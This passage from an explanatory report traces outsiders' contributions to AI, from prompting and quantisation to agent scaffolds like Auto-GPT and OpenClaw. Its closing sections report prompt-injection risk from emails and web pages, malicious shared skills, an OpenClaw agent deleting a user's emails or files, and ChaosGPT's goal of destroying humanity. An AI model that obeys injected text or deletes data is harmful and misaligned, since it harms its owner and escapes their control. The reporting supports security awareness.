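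The players were therefore at least a year ahead of this paper, but Anthropic probably didn't need them to come up with the idea. Films and voice assistants had made the helpful AI a familiar character long before 2020. OpenAI also had the idea early, since its website for trying out GPT-3 offered a ready-made prompt for a friendly and helpful assistant. Prompting alone produced only a rough version of ChatGPT, because a model that has only been prompted to play an assistant can drift out of character or start writing the human's lines as well as its own. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI used conversations that people had written for the purpose and many human judgements of which answer was better. The players may well have been among the first to see how well a general model could play this part, but nobody has shown that a laboratory learned it from them.

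### How long do prompting discoveries last?

Developers eventually trained both of these behaviours into their models. That is a success for the ideas, but it makes the prompts themselves redundant. Since 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have tested well-known prompting advice in a series called *Prompting Science*. They ask a model the same difficult questions many times with each prompt to rule out lucky runs.

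The second report in the series, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025), tested whether asking models to think step by step improved their answers to graduate-level science questions. For models without built-in reasoning, the request slightly raised average accuracy but made answers less consistent, so the models sometimes got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy and took about 20% to 80% longer to answer. Some models without built-in reasoning already wrote out steps without being asked, so the request added less.

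Other popular techniques did no better. In August 2025 the Wharton team reported that offering a model a tip or threatening it generally made no significant difference to its scores. Users had widely recommended tips, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had endorsed threats. In December the team reported that telling a model to act as an expert didn't generally make it more accurate on factual questions. Five years earlier, mentioning a "masterful French translator" in the prompt had seemed to help GPT-3 a great deal. The two results are compatible because GPT-3 relied on the prompt to indicate what kind of text to continue, while current models are already trained to give good answers.

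These experiments used exam questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about prompts for tone, format or the details of a particular job. They also tested single short instructions, whereas skilled users do more than add one sentence to a prompt.

Chain of thought also helped with fewer kinds of task than its fame suggests, even before models began to do it unprompted. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that it helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic. On a broad test of general knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. *Mind Your Step (By Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse on when they stop to think, and found some on which chain of thought made models worse too.

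Asking models to think step by step has lost most of its value, but they still benefit from writing out the steps. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) estimated how well frontier models do without a chain of thought. According to Gwern's directory, the models had about a 50% chance of solving a problem three minutes long, which suggests that they still depend heavily on written reasoning for anything longer.

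Written steps may become less important too if developers can give models something like an internal memory to work with. Gwern had suggested that models needed to write things down because they lacked one. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

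New prompting techniques still appear, but they no longer come mainly from hobbyists. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan and colleagues at Google found that giving a model the same prompt twice could make its answers more accurate. This helps models that aren't using built-in reasoning, so it may lose its value in the same way.

Asking a model to reason step by step was useful for roughly four years, from July 2020 until reasoning models arrived in late 2024. General techniques like this are the easiest for developers to copy, because they improve scores on tests that every laboratory already runs. A prompt that explains how one school marks its essays should last longer, because even a better model will still need the school's criteria. But it does much less for AI progress, since it's of little use outside that school.

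## What have outsiders contributed to the models themselves?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, and few outsiders had the weights of a recent, capable model to work on until Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, they were running it on laptops and had trained it to follow instructions. Since then, outsiders have done a lot to make models cheaper to run and adapt, and they have invented a few methods that large developers now use. They have improved the general ability of the underlying models much less, mainly because they can't afford the computing.

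Open-weight language models existed before LLaMA. Independent researchers founded the non-profit EleutherAI in 2020. According to its executive director, Stella Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, it had released three models that were each the largest open-source language model in the world at the time. But LLaMA was more capable for its size, because Meta had trained fairly small models for an unusually long time. Meta also had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so outsiders had an obvious first improvement to make.

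### Fitting a model onto a laptop

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. LLaMA's weights were 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so 7 billion of them take 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits, or half a byte each, they take 3.5 gigabytes. Many laptops in 2023 had 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 4-bit version but not the 16-bit one.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits per weight | Memory at 4 bits per weight |
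|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Largest LLaMA (65 billion) | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| Kimi K3, from 2026 (2.8 trillion) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the weights have to be rounded. A simple method divides them into small groups and stores a scale for each group. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.337 is stored as 3, which the program later reads back as 0.3. The scales also take up space. In one common format, 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 3.9 gigabytes for the smallest LLaMA.

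Engineers had long quantised other neural networks, and academics had adapted the idea to large language models before LLaMA leaked. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., August 2022) introduced a way to run them at 8 bits, and *GPTQ* (Frantar et al., October 2022) got down to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran a 4-bit LLaMA on a MacBook's ordinary processor. A leaked Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, called this the first version fast enough to be practical without a graphics card.

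Quantisation lets more people experiment with models and makes each experiment cheaper, though it doesn't advance AI directly, because it makes a model slightly worse. One user worked out that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. But the largest open-weight models are still too big for hobbyists to run. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of nearly 60 high-end gaming cards.

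### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made fine-tuning cheap by reducing how many numbers have to be trained. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in 2021, almost two years before the leak. Many of the grids of weights in the smallest LLaMA have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA keeps the original grid, W, unchanged and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin grids, B (4,096 rows and 8 columns) and A (8 rows and 4,096 columns). The fine-tuned model uses W + BA. The thin grids contain only 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as W. This limits which corrections LoRA can learn, but they are usually enough to teach a model a new style or format.

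On 13 March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. The programmer Eric Wang then used LoRA to do the same training within hours on a single gaming graphics card. According to the Google memo, a typical LoRA update soon cost about $100. People could also share the small file of corrections that LoRA produced without sharing Meta's weights, which Meta had licensed only for research. In May, Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined LoRA with 4-bit weights in *QLoRA*, which let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one professional card.

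LoRA is still useful on much larger models. LMSYS (2026), a group that began as a collaboration between universities, used it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the 4-bit weights of Kimi K3. In a 12-hour run, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43% to 77%. The starting score is low for such a large model, so the training may have partly recovered ability the model already had. LoRA made the run much cheaper, but LMSYS still needed enough hardware to hold the whole model.

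### Reading longer texts

Hobbyists can claim more credit for extending the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. LLaMA's was 2,048 tokens, or about three pages.

LLaMA represents the order of tokens with rotary position embeddings, a method that Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced and EleutherAI's early models helped to popularise. It works like a clock with 64 hands, each of which turns by a fixed angle for every token. Hand number d (from 0 to 63) turns by 10,000^(−2d/128) radians, so the fastest hand goes round about once every 6 tokens and the slowest about once every 54,000. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their hand positions indicates how far apart they are. LLaMA was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest hand covers less than 4% of a full turn. In longer texts, the slow hands reach angles that never came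 up in training, and the model's output deteriorates badly.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev suggested extending a model's context window by a factor s by dividing every token's position by s. Extending a 2,048-token window to 8,192 tokens makes s equal to 4, so token 8,000 gets the rotation angles that token 2,000 used to have. The model then needs a little fine-tuning to adapt to the smaller spacing between positions. Researchers at Meta had the same idea at about the same time and published it that month in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023). They found that the extended models kept most of their ability on short texts.

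Slowing every hand makes it harder to tell neighbouring tokens apart, because the fast hands now move only a quarter as far from one token to the next. Within days, a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a solution on r/LocalLLaMA that changed three lines of code. It replaces the base of 10,000 with 10,000 × s^(128/126), which is about 82,700 when s is 8. The fastest hand keeps its speed, the slowest slows by a factor of s, and the others slow by amounts in between. EleutherAI later explained that this change worked better than Meta's method without fine-tuning but worse after fine-tuning.

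Two more ideas appeared informally. In a proposed change to a program on GitHub, bloc97 adjusted each hand's speed according to how many times it turns within the original window. Hands that turn more than 32 times keep their speed, hands that don't complete a single turn become s times slower, and the rest slow by an amount in between. Another user, emozilla, suggested on Reddit that s should grow with the length of the text, so that the model handles short texts as well as before.

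Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, wrote up these ideas and added one more. A model gives each earlier token an attention score, then converts the scores into weights. YaRN multiplies the scores by (0.1 × ln(s) + 1)², or about 1.6 when s is 16, so that the model concentrates more on the most relevant tokens. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's window from 4,096 tokens to 65,536 by training it on about 1.7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text Meta had used. They reported that YaRN needed a tenth as much text as earlier methods. The paper's contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", so the people who posted the ideas apparently also wrote the paper. *YaRN* later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

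Testing the idea took so little training that people with modest resources could do it, though compute still limited them. Peng and colleagues didn't have enough compute for a separate full run with a window of 131,072 tokens, so they trained the 65,536-token model for another 200 steps.

Developers took up these methods quickly. Alibaba used emozilla's version in Qwen 7B within a few months. DeepSeek has since used YaRN, as has OpenAI in its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025. Meta raised the base to 1 million in Code Llama in August 2023. Peng and colleagues regarded this as bloc97's method, but Meta had its own name for it and may have found it independently.

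But hobbyists probably had little effect on the most capable models of the time. Anthropic's Claude could already process 100,000 tokens at once in May 2023, a month before kaiokendev's post. The posts mainly sped up the development of open-weight models, and may have done so by only a few months, since Meta was working on the same problem.

Universities have contributed more than hobbyists to the basic design of models. In 2022 Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which calculates the same attention weights as earlier methods but moves less data in and out of a chip's main memory. It became a standard part of training. Biderman argues that the key components of every large language model came from researchers who released their work openly, many of them at universities and non-profits. She was asking US senators to fund such research, and openly published work does not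 always come from outsiders. Google, for example, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models.

### How outsiders build on each other's work

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied how people on r/LocalLLaMA work together. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and analysed 134 of them closely.

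Researchers studying an online community found a recurring cycle in which someone posts a useful but incomplete piece of work, others point out what is missing, and some of them supply it. For example, one member posted a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM along with a new training method, but could not afford to apply the method to other sizes of model. Commenters asked for those sizes, and other members donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantised copies. In another case, a member started KoboldCpp, a more stable version of llama.cpp, in response to repeated complaints that llama.cpp updates broke older files.

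Members also checked each other's claims. They objected when someone seemed to have picked only the tests on which a model did well, and they reported when a model with impressive scores failed at their own tasks. Such retesting, though informal, can separate real discoveries from lucky results. Karpathy wrote in 2023 that he trusted almost no evaluations of language models except a public voting site and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA.

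Lee and colleagues chose the posts with the most comments in each topic, so their study shows how projects develop once they attract attention, but not how many good ideas went unnoticed. It also doesn't measure whether the models were better than what companies were producing. Volunteers could make WizardVicunaLM in more sizes because they had enough compute to fine-tune models that Meta had already trained, though none of them could have trained LLaMA itself.

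A comparison with ordinary open-source software suggests that outsiders rarely work on the underlying model. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with about as many models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The median software project had 24 recorded changes and the median model had 2. Among the people who had changed models published by organisations, 80% belonged to the organisation, 19% worked for Hugging Face, and 1.09% were outsiders. By contrast, an earlier study found that outsiders made 57% of the changes to company-owned software, although this is a share of changes rather than of people.

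On the software projects, 43% of discussions were bug reports and 28% were suggestions for improvement. On the models, 40% were about problems with using them and 22% were about how well they performed. Ye and Zhou conclude that users of open models mostly adapt them to their own purposes instead of improving the base model.

Ten developers whom Ye and Zhou interviewed gave several reasons why it is hard for outsiders to improve a base model. A programmer can fix one part of a program and show exactly which lines changed, but nobody can assign separate layers of a language model to separate groups, or understand a change to its weights by reading it. Companies rarely share the training data. Testing an improvement to a base model can also mean training it again. One interviewee said that their company had invested more than $500 million in the previous year and spent 70% of it on computing.

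However, the 1.09% figure understates what outsiders do. People who fine-tune a model normally publish the result as a new model and leave the original unchanged. This comparison would also class work on llama.cpp and bloc97's proposed change as software, because both are on GitHub. Outsiders' most useful contributions have often been to the programs that run and train models, where they can still work as open-source programmers always have.

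### The "no moat" forecast

In spring 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in a memo that outsiders would soon overtake the laboratories. He circulated it inside Google in early April, according to Fortune (2023), and Patel and Ahmad published it in May. Sernau wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. In his view, outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

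Sernau reasoned that improvements accumulate. One person fine-tunes a model to follow instructions, another adds dialogue and a third adds tool use, all for very little money. A company that trains a giant model from scratch loses these additions. He therefore expected small models with many contributors to outdo large ones in the long run. He also expected that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open models would surpass OpenAI's unless it changed course.

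He was right that cheap fine-tuning would spread and that outsiders would keep finding ways to run models on small machines. His main forecast has been wrong so far. Companies kept training larger models from scratch, including open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, and the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Many people still pay for ChatGPT even though there are free models. Small models improved enormously, but much of the improvement came from companies training new ones rather than from volunteers adding one LoRA update to another.

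The mistake came partly from how people measured quality. Sernau thought the best open models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. One piece of evidence was Koala, a version of LLaMA that Berkeley researchers had fine-tuned on publicly available dialogues, many of them with ChatGPT. In more than half of the comparisons, people preferred Koala's answer to ChatGPT's or had no preference.

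The Koala researchers soon questioned this kind of evidence themselves. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters again judged the best imitations competitive with ChatGPT. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks heavily covered by the training examples. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters who didn't check the facts mistook this for ability. Starting from a larger base model improved the imitations a lot, but more imitation data made little difference.

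Imitation can still transfer ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written-out reasoning from its R1 model, and their mathematics scores rose sharply. These examples showed how to work through a problem as well as what a good answer looks like, and the base models were better than LLaMA. But DeepSeek had needed a great deal of compute to train R1, so this case doesn't support Sernau's claim that small groups could do without large models.

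Schneier and Waldo (2023) shared Sernau's optimism, predicting in *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* that open models would take power away from large companies, but they thought open-source communities were better at adopting innovations than at originating them. Quantisation and LoRA fit this description well. The work on context windows is an exception, as is a method that came out of a contest to train a small model quickly.

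### A contest that produced a new training method

In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan began a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors race to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was Karpathy's code for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to run. By January 2025 the record was under 3 minutes. Every record comes with its code, so others can rerun it and build on it.

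One of the biggest improvements was Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and several collaborators introduced in October 2024. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text. Muon cut the record from about 31 minutes to about 25.

For each grid of weights, training produces a gradient G, a grid of the same size that shows which changes would reduce the model's errors. Muon averages out some of the noise in G by keeping a running total, M = μ × (previous M) + G, where μ is slightly below 1. This total usually has a few very strong directions and many weak ones, so an ordinary update mostly changes the weights along the strong ones. Muon makes the directions about equally strong before it changes the weights.

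In mathematical terms, one can write M as USVᵀ, where U and V describe the directions and S contains their strengths, known as singular values. Muon replaces M with roughly UVᵀ, which has the same directions but strengths close to 1. The new weights are W − η × UVᵀ, where η sets the size of the step. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon scales M down and then applies this formula five times:

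X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The formula replaces each strength σ separately with 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. The table shows the results for a strong direction and one that starts ten times weaker.

| Times applied | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

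The strengths end up close enough to each other for training to work well, though they don't settle at exactly 1. Jordan suggested that making them similar helps because the weak directions matter for learning. The extra calculation typically adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Muon built on earlier work by researchers at Google, who published a related optimizer, Shampoo, in 2018, and by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse at MIT, who had worked on the mathematics behind Muon's update. The contest showed quickly and publicly which version worked. An attempt in October 2024 took 25 minutes on eight chips, which would cost about $10 at $3 per chip-hour, so people could test many ideas without a laboratory's budget.

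Those runs could not show whether Muon would work on a large model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, then tested it on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025) added two adjustments and reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimizer, to reach the same accuracy. Moonshot then used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. It had to add a further fix because some attention scores grew too large.

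Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters in use × the number of training tokens. By this measure, training Kimi K2 took about 400,000 times as much compute as the speedrun's starting point. Outsiders could invent Muon with very little compute, but establishing that it was worth using on large models took a company with a lot of compute.

Researchers still disagree about how much Muon speeds up training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., Stanford, September 2025) argued that many comparisons had exaggerated the benefits of new optimizers by tuning AdamW badly. With careful tuning, Muon and similar optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If the advantage keeps shrinking with size, a contest on small models will overstate how much the winning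 methods would help a frontier laboratory. Moonshot used Muon for its largest models, which suggests that the company found it worthwhile even at that scale.

### Experiments run by agents

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that leaves much of this searching to an AI agent. A person writes instructions in plain English. The agent then edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

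Karpathy left it running for about two days on his own small model. He reported that it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and that these also improved a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. He had already tuned this code by hand for months, so the result suggests that even an expert misses some improvements.

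Other people soon adapted the program to different computers and problems. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported that 37 experiments in one night improved the score of a small model for his company by 19%. Karpathy proposed that agents on many people's machines share their results, much as volunteers once lent their home computers to help search for extraterrestrial signals.

These early results are modest and self-reported. Repeatedly keeping whichever change scores best can also select lucky changes, so it matters that Karpathy's carried over to a deeper model. Autoresearch reduces the need for expertise because the agent does the programming. That makes compute more important, since someone with 1,000 chips can run 1,000 times as many experiments as someone with one. Frontier laboratories can run the same kind of search with more chips and better agents, on models much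 closer in size to the ones they sell.

### Beating the laboratories on a reasoning test

Outsiders have sometimes got higher scores from a laboratory's model than the laboratory had. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, tests entries on unpublished puzzles, which makes lucky or exaggerated results less likely.

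In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq scored 54% with a scaffold around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached the same level about a week later. In February 2026 Johan Land, working independently, scored 72.9% with a scaffold that combined many approaches and relied mainly on GPT-5.2. The best score for GPT-5.2 on its own was about 54%, so Land's scaffold brought out a lot of ability that OpenAI's own set-up had not.

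Land's record lasted only days, until Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. Land couldn't train a better model, so he compensated by spending more on each puzzle, about $39, to make many model calls. Google trained a better model and spent about $14 per puzzle. About a week later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without any special scaffold, for about $1 per puzzle.

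## How did users turn chat models into agents?

Besides the scaffolds that raised models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, users have written scaffolds that let a model search the web, edit files, send email and decide what to do next. These came in two main waves. The first, in spring 2023, produced Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which became famous within days but accomplished very little. The second began in November 2025 with OpenClaw, which people used for real errands, sometimes with results they regretted. The programs in both waves work in much the same way. The main difference is probably that laboratories had trained better models by the time of the second.

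### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT and the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI. Nakajima supplied the idea for BabyAGI and had GPT-4 write the code. Auto-GPT reached the top of GitHub's trending list, and at all hours enthusiasts were streaming their attempts to use it.

Both programs kept GPT-4 going by using its answers to write its next prompts. Suppose a user wants to choose laptops for a primary school:

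1. The user types the goal, including the budget.
2. The program asks the model to divide the goal into tasks. The model might write "list suitable laptops", "find current prices" and "compare battery life".
3. The program sends the model the first task, along with the goal and any relevant earlier results. The model either answers or names an action, such as a web search, which the program then carries out.
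4. The program stores the result in a database.
5. The program shows the model the result and asks it to add any new tasks and put the list in order of priority. It then goes back to step 3, until the list is empty or the user stops it.

BabyAGI stored earlier results in a database because GPT-4 keeps nothing from one prompt to the next. It converted each result into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then included in the prompt those whose numbers were closest to the current task's. Auto-GPT could also browse the web and save files, and it normally ran each action only after the user approved it.

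By mid-April people had posted many predictions about Auto-GPT but few results. Some said it was quicker than GPT-4 alone for market research. Others found that it wandered off the subject, left tasks half finished or repeated the same action indefinitely. One person who tried both programs found that they lost track of jobs as simple as writing blog posts from a list. GPT-4 did such jobs well in a chat, and this user concluded that a person's constant small corrections mattered more than they seemed to.

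### Why the loop usually failed

The programs wandered partly because they asked the model for new tasks. If each finished task leads to r new ones on average, and r is less than 1, a list that starts with 3 tasks will grow to about 3 ÷ (1 − r) in total, which is 6 if r is 0.5 and 30 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the list may never end. GPT-4 can nearly always suggest another task, so a program that keeps asking can easily end up with 30 tasks when 6 would be enough.

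Long lists are hard to finish because errors compound, just as they did in GPT-3's arithmetic.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting 20 steps right | Steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time fails at a 20-step task about seven times out of eight. But someone chatting with the same model, who notices every bad reply and asks again, needs about 22 replies to get 20 good ones (20 ÷ 0.9).

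An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it checks its own work. If it got 90% of steps right, repairing 80% of its mistakes would raise that to 98%, and its chance of completing 20 steps without an error would rise from 12% to 67%. But Auto-GPT relied on GPT-4 to notice its own mistakes, and GPT-4 often missed them.

The table assumes that mistakes are independent, but real ones often aren't. A search that finds nothing does little harm, but if the program stores a wrong price in its database, that price can turn up in many later prompts.

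The last column of the table suggests why agents could go from useless to useful quite suddenly. A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% seems only somewhat better in a chat, where the user corrects its mistakes anyway, but an agent that uses the model can handle tasks about ten times as long.

### Herd's forecast and what became of it

In April 2023 Seth Herd, a researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, argued that these programs would speed up AI progress and change work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He compared the loop to the human ability to decide what to do next, and the database to the ability to remember what has happened. He argued that improving either would make the other more useful. Because BabyAGI had taken only about three days to make, he expected the improvements to come easily too.

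Herd thought such agents had safety advantages. They plan in English, so people can read their plans. They also take their goals in English, so an owner can tell an agent to make money selling shoes but to ask before doing anything that might hurt someone. But anyone could build one, including people with bad intentions. Herd concluded that the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, even if that meant breaking all encryption.

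Someone set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, but it made no real progress. One of Herd's readers was less worried after watching it, because it planned even worse than he had expected. He took this as some evidence that connecting GPT models together wouldn't lead to general intelligence, though he conceded that it might work with a much better model.

Other readers objected to the safety argument. GPT-4 followed ethical instructions because OpenAI had trained it extensively to do so, and someone with a leaked model could remove that training. Agents might also stop planning in English if another form proved more efficient. OpenAI's Astra reportedly does some of its reasoning outside written steps, which suggests that this concern was reasonable. Breaking encryption would wreck internet security, while OpenAI could already monitor what customers did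 with its models.

Some people welcomed the experiments because GPT-4 was too weak to do much damage. They expected people to turn models into agents sooner or later, and thought it safer to find the problems early than to build the first agents from a far more capable model. A critic replied that Auto-GPT itself was the main evidence that people would do this anyway, and that hardly anyone had seriously asked them not to.

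Herd looked back at his forecast after o1 and similar reasoning models had appeared. He wrote that progress had been slower than he expected, and that he wasn't sure agents had changed alignment work. Models had been worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had thought, until developers trained them specifically for it. Agents had struggled to read web pages, whose underlying code is often messy, until developers used models that could look at the page as an image. And people had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents.

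Volunteers could write a better loop in an evening, but they could do little about the first two problems, because teaching a model to reason or to see required training by a laboratory. One of Herd's readers had predicted in 2023 that the large companies would develop agents more methodically than hobbyists did.

### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger finished the first version of OpenClaw in an hour, using a script he wrote to connect WhatsApp to Anthropic's Claude, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*. He could then text the model from his phone. Willison (2026) dates the first change to OpenClaw's published code to 25 November 2025. *Agents Unleashed* lists the project's earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Steinberger gave up "Clawdbot" in January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark objections.

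OpenClaw's blog suggests having the agent watch a parent's inbox for emails from school and send a Telegram message when homework is due. This use involves all the program's main parts. The messaging channel carries the parent's request from Telegram and later returns the reply. The model, which may run on a company's servers or on the parent's computer, reads the request and decides what to do. Tools let it open the inbox, and can also let it run commands, edit files and control a browser. The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files that record the parent's preferences and what the agent did on earlier days. Scheduled actions start the agent at set times, so it can check for new emails without being asked again.

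OpenClaw's loop is simpler than Auto-GPT's. The program sends the model the conversation, the relevant notes and a list of tools. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, repeating this until the model writes a reply. Auto-GPT required GPT-4 to maintain a task list and reorder it after every result, whereas OpenClaw leaves most of the planning to the model.

People also gave OpenClaw more manageable jobs than they had given Auto-GPT, whose popular goals included ending world hunger and, as a joke about AI risk, making paperclips. An OpenClaw job such as finding a school email and summarising it might take five steps, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all five about 95% of the time.

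Both the models and the programs changed between 2023 and 2025, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But if a working version took an hour to write, the program can't have been the hard part. Steinberger made a similar point in *Chancen der KI*, an interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*. He thought his contribution was to show people what the models could already do, and that the main thing lacking now was imagination about how to use them. OpenClaw therefore fits the idea of a capability overhang well, while Auto-GPT was an attempt to exploit one that mostly didn't exist yet.

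OpenClaw attracted a large following in late January 2026, about two months after its release. By February it had over 200,000 stars on GitHub according to TechTarget, or 196,000 by Willison's count. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) reports that GitHub regards it as the fastest-growing project in its history. A star is only a bookmark, but there were also signs of real use. In Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a user looking back on the first year recalls that people in Shenzhen queued to have it installed, and that Mac minis with extra memory sold out because so many people wanted to run it on one.

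### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where OpenClaw agents could post and vote but humans could only read. By early February it had over 1.4 million agents, according to TechTarget. Their posts included tips on building things, affectionate stories about their owners and debates about whether they were conscious, and some discussed an AI uprising. Elon Musk called the site "just the early stages of singularity", meaning the point at which AI begins to improve beyond human control.

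The posts were poor evidence of anything like that. Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, looked into some widely shared posts and found that some came from bots whose owners were promoting their own apps. He thought the site's content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on subjects that humans had chosen. Even a post that no human had steered would show little about an agent's intentions, because a language model trained on many stories about rebellious machines can easily produce similar ones.

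Readers also couldn't be sure which agent had posted what. TechCrunch's *Meta acquired Moltbook, the AI agent social network that went viral* reported that the site had left login credentials in its database exposed. Meta bought Moltbook anyway, saying it was interested in the site's always-on directory, which lets agents find and connect to one another.

### What went wrong

An assistant that can read someone's email and run commands on their computer can do a lot of damage if it makes a mistake or if a stranger gains control of it, and both happened with OpenClaw.

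Many owners left their installations open to the internet. According to Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?*, scans in January 2026 found tens of thousands that outsiders could reach, and two months later there were hundreds of thousands. These figures count installations at risk, not break-ins. Xataka also mentions a flaw that let an attacker take over an installation with a single click.

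Another problem came from "skills", packages of instructions and code that users share to teach the agent new jobs. Free sharing lets good ideas spread quickly among users, but it also let harmful software spread quickly. Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. The project then began working with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills.

Even if every skill were safe, an agent that reads emails and web pages from strangers may treat text in them as instructions from its owner. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, by a security consultant, explains that this risk matters more when one assistant has access to systems that companies used to secure separately.

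Steinberger acknowledged the dangers, telling CNBC that OpenClaw was a hobby project that needed careful configuration and wasn't yet suitable for non-technical users. Many of them installed it anyway.

Experts also had accidents with agents. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her data. Techzine says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says it deleted files from her Mac.

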